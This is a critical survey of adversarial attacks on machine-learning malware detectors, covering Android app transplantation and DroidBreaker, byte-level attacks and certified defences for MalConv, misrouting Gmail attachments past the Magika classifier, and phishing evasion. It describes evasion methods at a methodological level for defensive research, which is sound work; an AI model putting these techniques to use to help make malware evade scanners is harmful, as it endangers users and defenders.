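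The number of features an attacker must change is a useful measure of security only if those features are hard to change. Demontis and colleagues argued that they are. Android checks an app's code as it runs and may close the app over a single mistake, so an attacker who changes many features risks breaking the malware or leaving visible traces. But they also accepted that adding code that never runs is generally safe. They found that after enough changes, the feature vectors of malicious apps became almost identical to those of harmless ones, and no learning algorithm could then separate the two. Sec-SVM's protection thus depended on attackers being unable to make that many changes without breaking the app.

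### Transplanting code from harmless apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested that assumption with a white-box attack that copies pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. The attack only adds code, so the malware's own code stays in place.

The first stage builds a store of code slices. The attack takes slices from five donor apps for each of the 500 features that the detector most strongly associates with harmless apps. Each slice includes the code that its feature depends on, which also brings in other features. To estimate these side effects in advance, the attack inserts each slice into a nearly empty app and records which features appear. It discards a slice if its features together make an app look more malicious, which can happen even when the target feature looks harmless.

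The second stage chooses slices for a particular malicious app. If $r_j$ is the feature vector of slice $j$, side effects included, the slice can only add the features that the app does not already have, so its expected contribution to the score is

$$w^\top (r_j \wedge \neg x).$$

The attack ranks the slices by this number and takes them in order until the predicted score falls below zero. This is a greedy search, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never reconsiders. The attack skips slices that would add more than one permission, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous. It then inserts all the chosen slices together and scores the finished app again.

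The added code is meant never to run. It sits behind conditions that are always false when the app runs, but a program analysing the code without running it would find this hard to determine. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore held that the attack's design met two requirements of their formalization: the app would behave as before, and a filter that removes unused code would leave the additions in place. To check behaviour directly, they installed and started each app on an emulator, a simulated phone. They called this a smoke test and noted that it could not explore everything an app does.

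### Why the number of features was a poor measure

The experiments used 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. A third of the apps went into the test set, including 5,952 malicious ones. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only the malicious apps that each detector caught in their original form, 5,330 for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, therefore missed 31% of the test malware before any attack, compared with 10% for DREBIN. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy partly to the defence and partly to small training problems in their own version of it.

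The attack was run at two strengths. The weaker version stopped once an app crossed the decision boundary, and the stronger one continued until the app scored well inside the range of harmless apps. Both versions evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM every time, but this 100% excludes apps for which FlowDroid, the research software that did the transplanting, raised an exception. FlowDroid finished without errors on 89.5% of apps in the weaker attack on DREBIN and 85% in the stronger, compared with 80.4% and 73.3% for Sec-SVM. If those failures are counted, the attack evaded Sec-SVM on at most about four apps in five.

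Pierazzi and colleagues treated the exceptions as bugs in a prototype, with no bearing on whether an evasive app could exist. That is fair as a claim about what is possible in principle, but an attacker using the same tool would still have lost those apps, and would have lost more of them in settings that required adding more features.

Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features than evading DREBIN, but Pierazzi and colleagues argued that this was a poor measure of the attacker's effort. One slice changes several features at once, so evading a detector that requires seven changes may take the same single insertion as evading one that requires two. The apps built to evade Sec-SVM differed little in their general statistics from those built to evade DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than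 2,000.

The original measurement could be accurate for vectors with up to fifteen changes and still overstate robustness, because real attackers had no reason to stop at fifteen.

### Running the apps again

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the transplanted apps worked. They argue that attack papers had overestimated success by relying on smoke tests, and they used three tests of increasing strictness.

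An app passes the first test if it can be repackaged and installed. In the second, an automated tool operates the app on a real phone, and the app fails if the system log records a fatal error or shows that supposedly inactive code has run. The third compares traces, or records of the app's calls to sensitive system functions, and the altered app fails if it never makes a call that the original made. Each run lasted four minutes. To keep the testing manageable, Scano and colleagues applied the installation test to up to 100 altered apps per attack and the other two to at most 50.

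They contacted the original authors about the transplantation attack and tried several versions of the Android build tools, but the original code still built only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. The four apps installed, but none ran properly.

The always-false condition that guards the added code caused the build failures. Once it was compiled, the transplanting software could not recognize it as a place to insert anything. A small rewrite fixed this, and the attack then built all 100 apps, all of which evaded both detectors and installed. But the 50 that Scano and colleagues ran all failed at startup, because FlowDroid had added malformed copies of system classes that Android would not load.

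The second repair removed those classes, which the apps did not need, and all 50 apps then ran without fatal errors. The paper gives inconsistent results for the trace test, with 32 of the 50 apps (64%) passing in its table and 38 (76%) in its text. Scano and colleagues attribute the failures to the guarding conditions, which run even though the code behind them does not, and can affect the app's later calls. If they are right, keeping the added code inactive was not enough to leave the app's behaviour unchanged.

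The trace test can err in both directions, because a missing call may be unrelated to the malicious function and a four-minute run may never trigger that function. Random differences between two runs probably explain little of the result, since 46 of 50 apps altered by Scano and colleagues' own attack passed the same test.

The startup failures show that the published code no longer produced working apps on this phone, but not that the thousands of apps in the original experiment never worked. Pierazzi and colleagues reported that their apps had started on an emulator. The phone ran Android 11, which came out after they had first published the attack. Changes in Android or in the build tools may account for some of the difference.

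Scano and colleagues also found that the attack changed more features than it was designed to. The attack's estimate was an average of 5.0 changed features per app against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps had 20.7 and 26.6. The estimate covered the slices themselves but not the supporting code that FlowDroid brought in with them. The unplanned features did not stop the apps from evading detection, but the apps grew by about 24%, and each had more than 900 altered components on average.

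### The same tests on other attacks

Adversarial Deep Ensemble (ADE), an attack from 2020, adds or hides individual components instead of transplanting whole slices. Scano and colleagues could not get it to build any apps from their data and judged that repairing it would mean rewriting much of the code, so they tested apps that ADE's developers had released. All of these installed, but 30 of the 50 they ran crashed, and only 8 passed the trace test. Some crashed because ADE had put text where the program could not store it, and others because it had renamed a component in one place but not another.

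AdvDroidZero, from 2023, is a black-box attack that transplants components from harmless apps and uses the detector's responses to choose among them. Of 100 apps, 66 passed the installation test. Of the 50 that Scano and colleagues ran, 42 had clean logs and 28 passed the trace test. EvadeDroid, a black-box attack that first appeared in 2021, transplants code to add calls to system functions. Scano and colleagues rate how well it preserves an app's function as "medium", but they did not run it.

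Their own attack, DroidBreaker, makes small additions and also disguises things that are already in the app. Before it attacks, it tries out the candidate edits and drops any that stop the app from building. The white-box version keeps track of side effects in a matrix $E$, with an entry of $+1$ where an edit adds a feature, $-1$ where it removes one and 0 where it has no effect. If the vector $t$ marks the chosen edits, the predicted features are

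$$x' = x + \Pi(Et),$$

where $\Pi$ keeps the result within the values that features can take. An edit that hides one suspicious feature but introduces another may gain nothing, and the matrix reveals this before anyone builds the app. Pierazzi and colleagues had considered it generally infeasible to calculate side effects exactly in advance. For small edits and DREBIN's text-string features, Scano and colleagues found that simple string matching was enough.

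| Attack | Installed | Clean logs | Passed trace test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 4 built | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 (38 in the text) |
| ADE, released apps | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
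| DroidBreaker, white-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker, black-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Scano and colleagues attribute DroidBreaker's four white-box failures to causes outside the attack. Two apps had protection against repackaging and broke even when rebuilt with no changes, and for the other two the recording software could not capture a full trace. The researchers give the same explanation for the black-box failures.

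In the black-box comparison, each attack could query the detector up to 40 times per app. On the older of two datasets, AdvDroidZero had a raw success rate of 84% against DREBIN and 89% against Sec-SVM, while DroidBreaker had rates of 94% and 96%. After Scano and colleagues adjusted for broken apps, the rates fell to 48% and 51% for AdvDroidZero and to 86% and 88% for DroidBreaker.

The adjusted figures are estimates of the valid success rate, because Scano and colleagues multiplied each raw rate by one average functional rate per attack, taken over both datasets and all the detectors. That average may not hold for every dataset and detector. On the newer dataset, AdvDroidZero's raw success against DREBIN was only 31%, and the apps that evaded there may have broken more or less often than the others. Even if exactly 56% of the apps altered to evade DREBIN on the older dataset worked, the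 valid success rate there could be anywhere from 40% to 56%.

Only 66 of AdvDroidZero's 100 apps installed. If the 50 apps in the later tests had been drawn at random from all 100, about a third should have failed to install, yet 42 ran with clean logs. The 50 therefore almost certainly came from the 66 that installed. If so, the 56% leaves out installation failures, and the adjusted rates are too high unless the raw rates already excluded the apps that failed to install.

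The comparison may also be biased, because Scano and colleagues were evaluating rivals to their own attack, using tests they had designed, and they knew their own code far better. They did repair the transplantation attack twice, which greatly improved its results. Four of them had also worked on Sec-SVM, so they had some reason to welcome doubts about the attack that defeated it, although Sec-SVM did no better in their own results.

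### A weak defence, and weaker evidence against it

In the white-box tests, DroidBreaker evaded both detectors on every app. It needed to change an average of one feature for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, no more than an attack on feature vectors alone needed. Sec-SVM's limit on weights made the attacker change about six times as many features, as intended, but it gave little protection because six small edits rarely damage an app.

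These numbers cannot be compared directly with the original two and fifteen, which marked the point where detection fell to 60% on other data, but they do undercut the assumption used to interpret those figures. Demontis and colleagues had already found that the best attack on Sec-SVM mostly removed features, because the limits had left larger weights on the signs of malware than on the signs of harmless apps. DroidBreaker can hide features as well as add them, whereas the transplantation attack could only add them.

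The judgement that Sec-SVM was weak requires only that attackers can make working apps that evade it. DroidBreaker and the repaired transplantation attack both support that, so the judgement does not depend on the 2019 apps. The share of apps that work is important for another conclusion by Pierazzi and colleagues, that attackers could produce evasive malware automatically and in bulk. Their 100% figure described only how the detector classified the finished files. Their evidence that the files were still working malware was the design of the attack and a smoke test, and later tests found faults that neither had revealed. With two repairs, between 64% and 76% of a sample of 50 passed the trace test. That result does not establish the rate for the original apps, but it gives good reason to doubt that the rate was close to 100%.

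DroidBreaker drops two of the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set, plausibility to a human inspector and robustness to preprocessing. It also adds manifest entries that nothing in the app uses. They had criticized an earlier attack for doing this, because a defender could find and delete such entries.

Scano and colleagues reply that no machine-learning malware detector yet applies such filters, that unused code is hard to identify reliably, and that malware has to get past a detector, not an analyst. They add that Pierazzi and colleagues never asked human judges whether the transplanted apps looked genuine. This is a reasonable defence of testing Sec-SVM as published. A version that first cleaned up the manifest might be harder to evade, but these experiments do not show by how much.

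### Commercial scanners

Scano and colleagues also submitted apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 commercial scanners. They used DroidBreaker to try to reduce the number of scanners that raised an alarm, with at most ten queries per app.

An altered Android app needs a new digital signature before it will install. The new signature changes the file's fingerprint, and some scanners recognize known malware by its fingerprint alone. An altered app could therefore escape these scanners even if the alterations themselves had no effect. Scano and colleagues measured this by re-signing 100 malicious apps without changing anything else.

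On average, 27% of scanners flagged the original apps, 22% flagged the re-signed ones and 13% flagged the apps that DroidBreaker had altered. The attack cut detections by about half compared with the original apps, but by about 41% compared with the re-signed ones, which is the fairer comparison. The effect of re-signing varied widely between malware families. For the joker family, the number of scanners that flagged the malware fell from 23 to 14 with re-signing alone and to 8 with the full attack, so re-signing explains most of the drop. For the zdtad family, it fell from 22 to 21 and then to 15.

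Thirteen per cent of 70 scanners is about nine. Pierazzi and colleagues had labelled an app as malware when at least four scanners flagged it, so the average altered app would still count as malware by their rule. But someone with only one scanner on their phone depends on that scanner to detect the app. Scano and colleagues report that the mobile products of Symantec and Avast missed most of the altered apps, although they do not say how many of the re-signed apps those products missed.

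## Windows malware detectors that read raw bytes

An attacker who finds a feature vector that evades DREBIN still has to build an app that produces it. Some Windows detectors take the file's raw bytes as input, so an attacker can save any vector of bytes as a file. This largely removes the inverse feature-mapping problem, but few such files would run, so the attacker still has to keep the program working.

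### Two ways to read a program

The best-known detector of this kind is MalConv, a neural network that Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. It reads the first 2 MB of a file and pads shorter files to that length. A learned table turns each byte into eight numbers. The network splits the file into blocks of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to every block. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file, and its last layers turn those 128 values into a probability that the file is malware.

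The network keeps the maxima but not their positions, so a block at the end of a file can influence the result as much as the program's main code. Bytes beyond the first 2 MB have no effect. A successor, MalConv2, raised the limit to 16 MB, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024). *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces the work from MalConv to detectors built on transformers. Most robustness studies still attack MalConv.

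EMBER is a public dataset of Windows programs and also the name of a detector trained on it. The detector summarizes each file in 2,381 hand-designed features, which a large set of decision trees then scores. According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020), the features cover the functions a program imports, the distribution and randomness of its bytes, and the properties of its header and sections. An attacker who targets EMBER faces the same problem as one who targets DREBIN, because the features do not determine the file and adding one section changes several of them at once.

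### Which bytes a program can spare

Attacks from image research don't transfer easily to Windows programs, even though a byte and a greyscale pixel are both whole numbers from 0 to 255. Raising a pixel from 116 to 117 makes a dot very slightly brighter. On the processors that most Windows machines use, the same change to a byte can turn an instruction that jumps if two values are equal into one that jumps if they are unequal, which reverses a decision in the program. A change elsewhere in the file can stop Windows from loading the program.

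Some bytes in a Windows program matter much less than others. The program begins with headers that tell the system how to load it, followed by sections that hold code and data. Ling and colleagues note that the headers include material used only for compatibility with MS-DOS, and that a file can end with data that Windows never maps into memory. Sections often contain unused space as well. An attacker can write in these places, append bytes, or add or rename a section. *Dissecting Malware in the Wild* (2021) also lists a subtler change, which rearranges instructions without altering their combined effect.

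*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) argues that a scanner should quarantine malware even if an edit has stopped it from working as intended. That requirement is sensible, and it justifies testing scanners on broken files. But an attacker gains nothing from a broken file, so these tests cannot measure how often attacks succeed.

### From appended bytes to rewritten code

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, added bytes only at the end of the file, the safest place to add them. Their white-box attack uses the network's gradient to choose the bytes, and it evaded MalConv on at most 60% of files. The argument that the altered malware still works relies on the file format, because Windows does not run bytes it never loads.

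In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) asked whether such results depended on small training sets. They trained MalConv on a production-scale collection and found that some earlier attacks were less effective than first reported. They also developed an attack that writes into the unused space between parts of a program. This attack also relies on the file format to keep the program working.

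Later results make it hard to say that more training data always helps the detector. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) attacked two copies of MalConv, one trained on about 42,000 files (the Sleipnir2 dataset) and one on about 223,000 (VTFeed). The attack on unused space succeeded on 57.9% of files against the first and 96.0% against the second. GAMMA, a black-box attack that adds sections taken from harmless programs, succeeded on 99.2% against the first and 76.2% against the second. An attack's success rate against MalConv therefore depends partly on the files the detector was trained on, but the two collections also came from different sources, so training size may not explain either difference.

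How well GAMMA works depends heavily on the set-up. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*. When Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran it in *DRSM*, it evaded their copy of MalConv on only 24% of files.

Lucas, Sharif and colleagues went further in *Malware Makeover* (2021) and altered the code itself. One of their techniques reorders instructions or replaces them with equivalents. The other, displacement, moves pieces of code to a new section and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. A defender cannot undo these changes by trimming the end of the file.

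Displacement evaded MalConv on 89.5% of the 200 files that Saha and colleagues attacked. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it succeeded with white-box access on 73.8% and 94.1% of files in the two datasets, but without that access on 0.8% and 10.9%. Huang and colleagues counted every file whose classification flipped, so these are raw success rates. The transformations are designed to preserve behaviour, so the programs should still work if the software applied them correctly. However, the Android apps that crashed at startup also came from an attack designed to preserve behaviour.

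### Running the rewritten programs

*PhantomCall* (2026) tests that assumption more directly. Its black-box attack adds small functions that leave the program's state unchanged, then reroutes some existing calls so that the program also runs these functions. The attack chooses the details through a search guided by the detector's score. It mainly targets detectors that analyse which functions call which, but the paper also tests it on MalConv.

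The malware was submitted to a public repository in 2025. The study removed packed files (those with compressed or encrypted code) and any over 1.9 MB, and kept only files that MalConv caught. With MalConv set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack evaded it on all 559 files. At 1%, where the detector flags more files, the best version succeeded on 99.45% of 3,662 files. Much of this success came from the search, since a version that picked its additions at random reached only 37.9% at the 1% setting.

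To check whether altered files still behaved like the originals, the study ran each original twice in a sandbox and each altered file once, and recorded the sequence of calls to Windows functions. Malware rarely behaves identically twice, so the study measured the distance between the two runs of every original and set the limit at the 99.5th percentile of those distances. An altered file passed if its distance from the original was below the limit. Of the evasive files tested, 86.3% passed at the 0.1% setting and 87.0% at the 1% setting.

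The sandbox test covered only files that had already evaded detection, so multiplying the two rates gives a valid success rate of about 86% at both settings if the tested files were typical. They may not have been, because a file qualified only if both runs of its original made at least 20 calls, and only 211 of the 559 files did. The test confirmed 182 working evasions out of 559 and left most of the rest unexamined. The limit may also be too loose because it reflects the most erratic malware in the group. A program that normally behaves consistently could change considerably and still pass.

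Many of the failures happened because the malware keeps data at the end of its file and looks for it at a fixed position. When the attack inserts a section, the data moves and the program can no longer find it. Checking only the code would miss this, because the program's own instructions may be intact.

Fine-tuning MalConv on 300 of the attack's files and 300 harmless ones reduced the share of files it missed at the 1% setting from 99.9% to 81.0%, and the attacker had to alter two to three times as many calls. A simple rule that flags executable code outside the usual section caught every altered file, but it also flagged 9.5% of harmless programs.

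### What randomized deletion certifies

Huang and colleagues certify robustness with randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results. Their method, RS-Del, creates each copy by deleting each byte independently with probability $p$. A version of MalConv trained on files altered this way classifies 1,000 copies, and the majority vote determines the predicted class. RS-Del then uses another 4,000 copies to conservatively estimate $\mu$, the share of all possible copies that the network would assign to that class.

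The certificate covers every file within $r$ edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one byte. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining copy could equally have come from the original file. Huang and colleagues prove that the winning class keeps at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$ of the vote after any mixture of $r$ edits. With equal thresholds for the two classes, the decision is safe while this stays at or above one half, so the largest certified number of edits is

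$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

The guarantee is statistical. It depends on the estimate of $\mu$, which the study made at a 95% confidence level.

At a deletion rate of $p = 99.5\%$ on the smaller dataset, the detector classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% for ordinary MalConv. The median certificate covered 137 edits. At 128 edits, certified accuracy, the share of files both classified correctly and certified, was 91%. Accuracy fell further on the larger dataset, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%, and the median certificate covered only 68 edits.

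### One page of code against 138 bytes

Take a malicious program of 1 MB, or 1,048,576 bytes, and suppose the detector is as confident as it can be, with $\mu = 1$. At $p = 99.5\%$ the formula gives

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.5}{\log 0.995} \right\rfloor = 138.$$

*PhantomCall* adds a section to the program and rounds its size up to a multiple of 4,096 bytes, the size of a memory page. The smallest addition is therefore one page, or 0.4% of the file, and many harmless programs contain extra sections. The number of edits between two files is at least the difference in their lengths, so the new file is at least 4,096 edits from the original. This is about 30 times the largest possible certificate, even if the section contains only zeros and the program never uses it.

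Raising the deletion rate $p$ could extend the certificate to 4,096 edits, but $p$ would have to be at least $2^{-1/4096}$, or about 99.983%. Each damaged copy of the program would then keep only about 177 of its million bytes. Accuracy had already fallen to 83.7% at a deletion rate of 99.9%.

Huang and colleagues offer two ways to extend the guarantee. The first is to shift the decision threshold, which protects malicious files more and harmless ones less. This raised the median for malware to 582 edits, still a seventh of a page. The second is to delete and count whole machine instructions instead of bytes. The median at $p = 99.5\%$ was again 137, now counted in instructions and other small chunks. But an instruction on these processors is at most 15 bytes long, so a page filled with code holds at least 273 of them, about twice that median.

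### Whether the certified files include the real attacks

Huang and colleagues defend their measure on several grounds, including a test of a widely used set of detection rules on a sample of programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could defeat most of those rules with a change that RS-Del can cover. This is a good reason to care about small edits, but it concerns hand-written rules and does not show that attackers on MalConv need to keep their edits small.

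They also argue that the number of edits is a reasonable proxy for effort, because many attacks work through repeated local changes and each round adds more bytes. This fits attacks in which every step takes effort, but it fits appended data poorly, since adding another thousand bytes takes almost none. *MAB-Malware* (2020) shows that the count can be a poor guide to how easily a detector is evaded. Its attack could evade the commercial scanners it tested by changing a single byte in some files, while EMBER's detector resisted changes of a few bytes. Yet the learned detectors were easier to evade overall, mostly by appending data.

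Huang and colleagues' most important argument is that the certified set includes many files that would not run or would no longer be malicious, which only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. They add that nobody knows how to specify the set of equivalent programs exactly. Both points are right for files within the certified distance. But including broken files nearby does not extend the guarantee to working files farther away, such as the one-page example, which is in the reachable set $R$ but outside the certified set $A$.

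Huang and colleagues tested several attacks that change thousands or millions of bytes, and they accept that such attacks remain an open problem. The table gives raw success rates for Sleipnir2 first, then VTFeed.

| Attack | Median edits | Ordinary MalConv | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields, black-box | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| MS-DOS header, black-box | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
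| Code displacement, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 94.1% | 56.7%, 74.5% |
| Unused space, white-box | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 96.0% | 85.3%, 43.9% |
| GAMMA, black-box | 2.10 MB | 99.2%, 76.2% | 54.1%, 100% |

The two attacks small enough for a certificate to cover almost never succeeded, even against ordinary MalConv. All the attacks that posed a serious threat made far more edits than the certificates cover. Smoothing often helped against these larger attacks, notably displacement, but it made the detector more vulnerable to the unused-space attack on one dataset and to GAMMA on the other. The certificates did not indicate this added vulnerability. These tests used a deletion rate of 97%, at which no certificate can cover more than 22 edits.

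### Votes from separate chunks

Saha and colleagues certify a different set, one that allows much larger changes. Their detector, DRSM, cuts MalConv's 2 MB input into equal windows, classifies each separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malware. The damage follows a fixed pattern, so the guarantee is exact. An attacker who changes one continuous block of $q$ bytes can touch at most

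$$\Delta = \lceil q/w \rceil + 1$$

windows of size $w$. Each window that switches sides narrows the winner's lead by two votes, so the verdict "malware" is safe if its lead is at least $2\Delta$.

With eight windows of 256 KB, a block of up to 255 KB can overlap at most two of them, so six malware votes out of eight are enough to certify a file. This version certified 40.85% of test files against blocks of that size and classified 97.79% correctly without an attack. A version with 24 windows certified 53.97%, but its windows are a third as large, so its certificate covers a correspondingly smaller block. Its accuracy without an attack was 90.24%.

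A new page of code fits easily inside 255 KB, but an attack may also have to edit other parts of the file. The *PhantomCall* attack alters a call in the existing code, adds a new section, and adds an entry for that section to the header. The voting argument can still cover these edits if they touch only three windows and move nothing else, because it depends on how many windows change, not on whether they are adjacent. Seven of the eight votes would then have to be for malware. Code displacement can change every window that contains code, and GAMMA's median addition is larger than the whole input.

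Insertions cause another difficulty because one extra byte near the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place, which changes the contents of all the later windows. The formula counts only the block itself, so it holds when an attacker overwrites bytes or adds them at the end, but not when they insert bytes in the middle. Huang and colleagues criticize DRSM for assuming a fixed-width input and for using an attacker model that published attacks readily break. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) treats overwritten patches and insertions as separate cases and derives certificates for both.

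DRSM resisted actual attacks better than its certificates alone would suggest. Appending bytes succeeded on 82.5% of files against ordinary MalConv but on 7% against DRSM with eight windows. The success rate of displacement attacks fell from 89.5% to between 1% and 42%, depending on the number of windows, although the certificates don't cover them. Saha and colleagues suggest that changes scattered across a file have less effect when separate windows vote. DRSM did worst against an attack that enlarges the MS-DOS header, which succeeded on up to 72% of files. Saha and colleagues class this as a change to a single block, but it possibly succeeded so often because a larger header moves everything after it.

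## Gmail's attachment scanner and other detectors in service

Researchers usually test a detector like MalConv alone and count an attack as successful if it fools that detector. A company that deploys such a detector runs it alongside other checks, which may stop a file that fooled the model. But a small mistake early in the sequence can keep a file from reaching the one check that would have caught it.

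### How Gmail picks a scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gmail handles attachments. A fast check first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, classifiers identify the file's type, and the file goes to a scanner for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive.

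One of the file-type classifiers is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. It reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file, 1,536 in all. At the time of the study, it distinguished 113 file types. Google says it sends 11% more files to specialized document scanners. Its developers had acknowledged that they did not design it to resist attack.

Magika doesn't judge whether a file is harmful, but its file-type label determines which scanner checks the file. If Magika mislabels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF scanner never checks it, and the scanner for Windows programs may not recognize the exploit. An attacker can therefore target Magika instead of the malware scanners. Magika is a much smaller model, and anyone can download it.

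### Five bytes without rules, thirteen with them

Gmail was running Magika with the same parameters as the public release, which the researchers confirmed by sending test files through Gmail with Google's permission. An outsider could therefore have mounted a white-box attack. The study's attack uses the network's gradient to find the most influential bytes, tries new values for them, keeps the best change and repeats.

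The first test ignored whether the altered files would still open. On 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika 90% of the time, and more than half of the files needed fewer than three changes. Three bytes are 0.2% of what Magika reads, though they are a negligible part of a file of several megabytes.

The second test allowed changes only where the file format tolerates them, for example in comments. It covered seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript. Changing thirteen bytes gave 90% success on every format, and with more changes the attack always worked. This is close to a valid success rate for misrouting, but Nasr and colleagues relied on the format rules to keep the files working and checked malicious behaviour only for the files in their live demonstration.

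### One PDF through the live system

For that demonstration, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and it arrived.

The researchers also had to get past checks other than Magika. Gmail blocks files with names ending in .exe, and it appears to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classifies it, so they removed the extension. They also altered the file to mislead older file-type tools, and they had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus products missed so that the signature check would not stop it. The delivered file still opened on Ubuntu 22, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore the extension first, and some people would hesitate to open such a file.

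One delivered file shows that the route can work, but it does not establish a success rate for Gmail. The 90% figure is the rate at which the attack misled Magika. Nasr and colleagues do not report a control test in which they sent the same PDF without its extension and without the changes aimed at the classifiers. They state that Gmail would have caught the unmodified file, but other products had already missed this PDF, so Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too.

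### Scrambling the router's input

Switching Gmail to private parameters might not have stopped the attack, because inputs built to fool one model often fool another. Nasr and colleagues tested this transfer by training substitute models on similar data. Ten-byte changes that fooled one substitute also fooled a separately trained target 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack on the target. When they attacked many substitutes at once, the changes transferred almost as often as the direct attack succeeded.

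Attacks also got past other defences. Changing which bytes the private model reads made transfer harder, but using a large set of substitute models raised the attack success rate back above 90%. Adversarial training helped only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training examples did. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 99% to 97% with ten-byte changes, and to below 90% with fifteen-byte changes.

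The defence that Google deployed splits Magika's input into 16-byte blocks and scrambles each block with one round of the AES cipher, using a secret key, before passing it to the network. Changing one byte of the file can then change several of the bytes the network receives, in a way that an attacker without the key cannot predict. The network can still learn to recognize file types, possibly because their patterns differ so much. One round had little effect on accuracy, but further rounds lowered it substantially. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

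Against this defence, an attacker with 512 substitutes succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. That is a large improvement, but real attackers can change more than 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file. They also found that large numbers of random changes could fool the defended model, and they accept that an attacker who had the key or could make enough queries would still succeed. They report that the published attacks no longer work on Gmail, but give no detection rates for the live system before or after the change.

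### From one model's errors to the pipeline's

Some invented numbers show how loosely the two are connected. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs, and the scanner for Windows programs catches 5% of them. If an attack misroutes a share $q$ of the PDFs, and those are as easy to detect as the rest, the pipeline catches

$$0.99(1-q) + 0.05q.$$

With $q = 0.9$, the pipeline catches 14.4%, and the excellent PDF scanner makes little difference. If a rule based on file names sends 95% of the misrouted files to the PDF scanner anyway, the effective $q$ falls to 0.045 and the pipeline catches 94.8%, even though Magika makes exactly the same errors.

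Facebook's defences against spam have a similar structure. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers, which look in turn for automated activity, fake or compromised accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. Researchers usually attack the kind of classifier found in the last layer. A black-box attack that sends many queries in a short time may never reach it, because the first layer blocks automated traffic. Blocked spammers also can't tell which layer caught them, so they don't know what to change. The description draws on Facebook's own experience but includes no detection rates.

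### What phishers were doing in July 2022

Attackers also differ in which part of a pipeline they can change. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of detectors for phishing websites, distinguishes between changes to the web page, changes made while the detector processes the page, and changes to the features that reach the model. A phisher controls the page but would need some access to the detector to make the other changes. The study found no statistically significant effect of its most realistic attacks on some detectors ($p = 0.22$) and called those detectors immune. That claim is too strong, because a test can miss an effect that exists.

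*SpacePhish* also argues that real attackers try to evade a detector only when the benefits outweigh the costs. To find evidence of what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The terms "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" returned only two and six results, respectively. They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector that compares screenshots of web pages using several image classifiers.

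In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 most frequently imitated domains, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers searched these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after 4,600 pages. The tricks they found were simple. Phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. Others had no logo or no company name. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably hadn't used gradients to make these pages, but that only the attackers could say for certain.

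This conclusion is limited because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. A fully successful attack makes the detector confident that a page is harmless, so the sample would have excluded it. The researchers also inspected the pages by eye and could have missed changes too subtle to see. The 100 pages are therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but only weak evidence that none of them use anything else. Not all of the pages count as successful evasions, although Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, later described them as having bypassed the detector.

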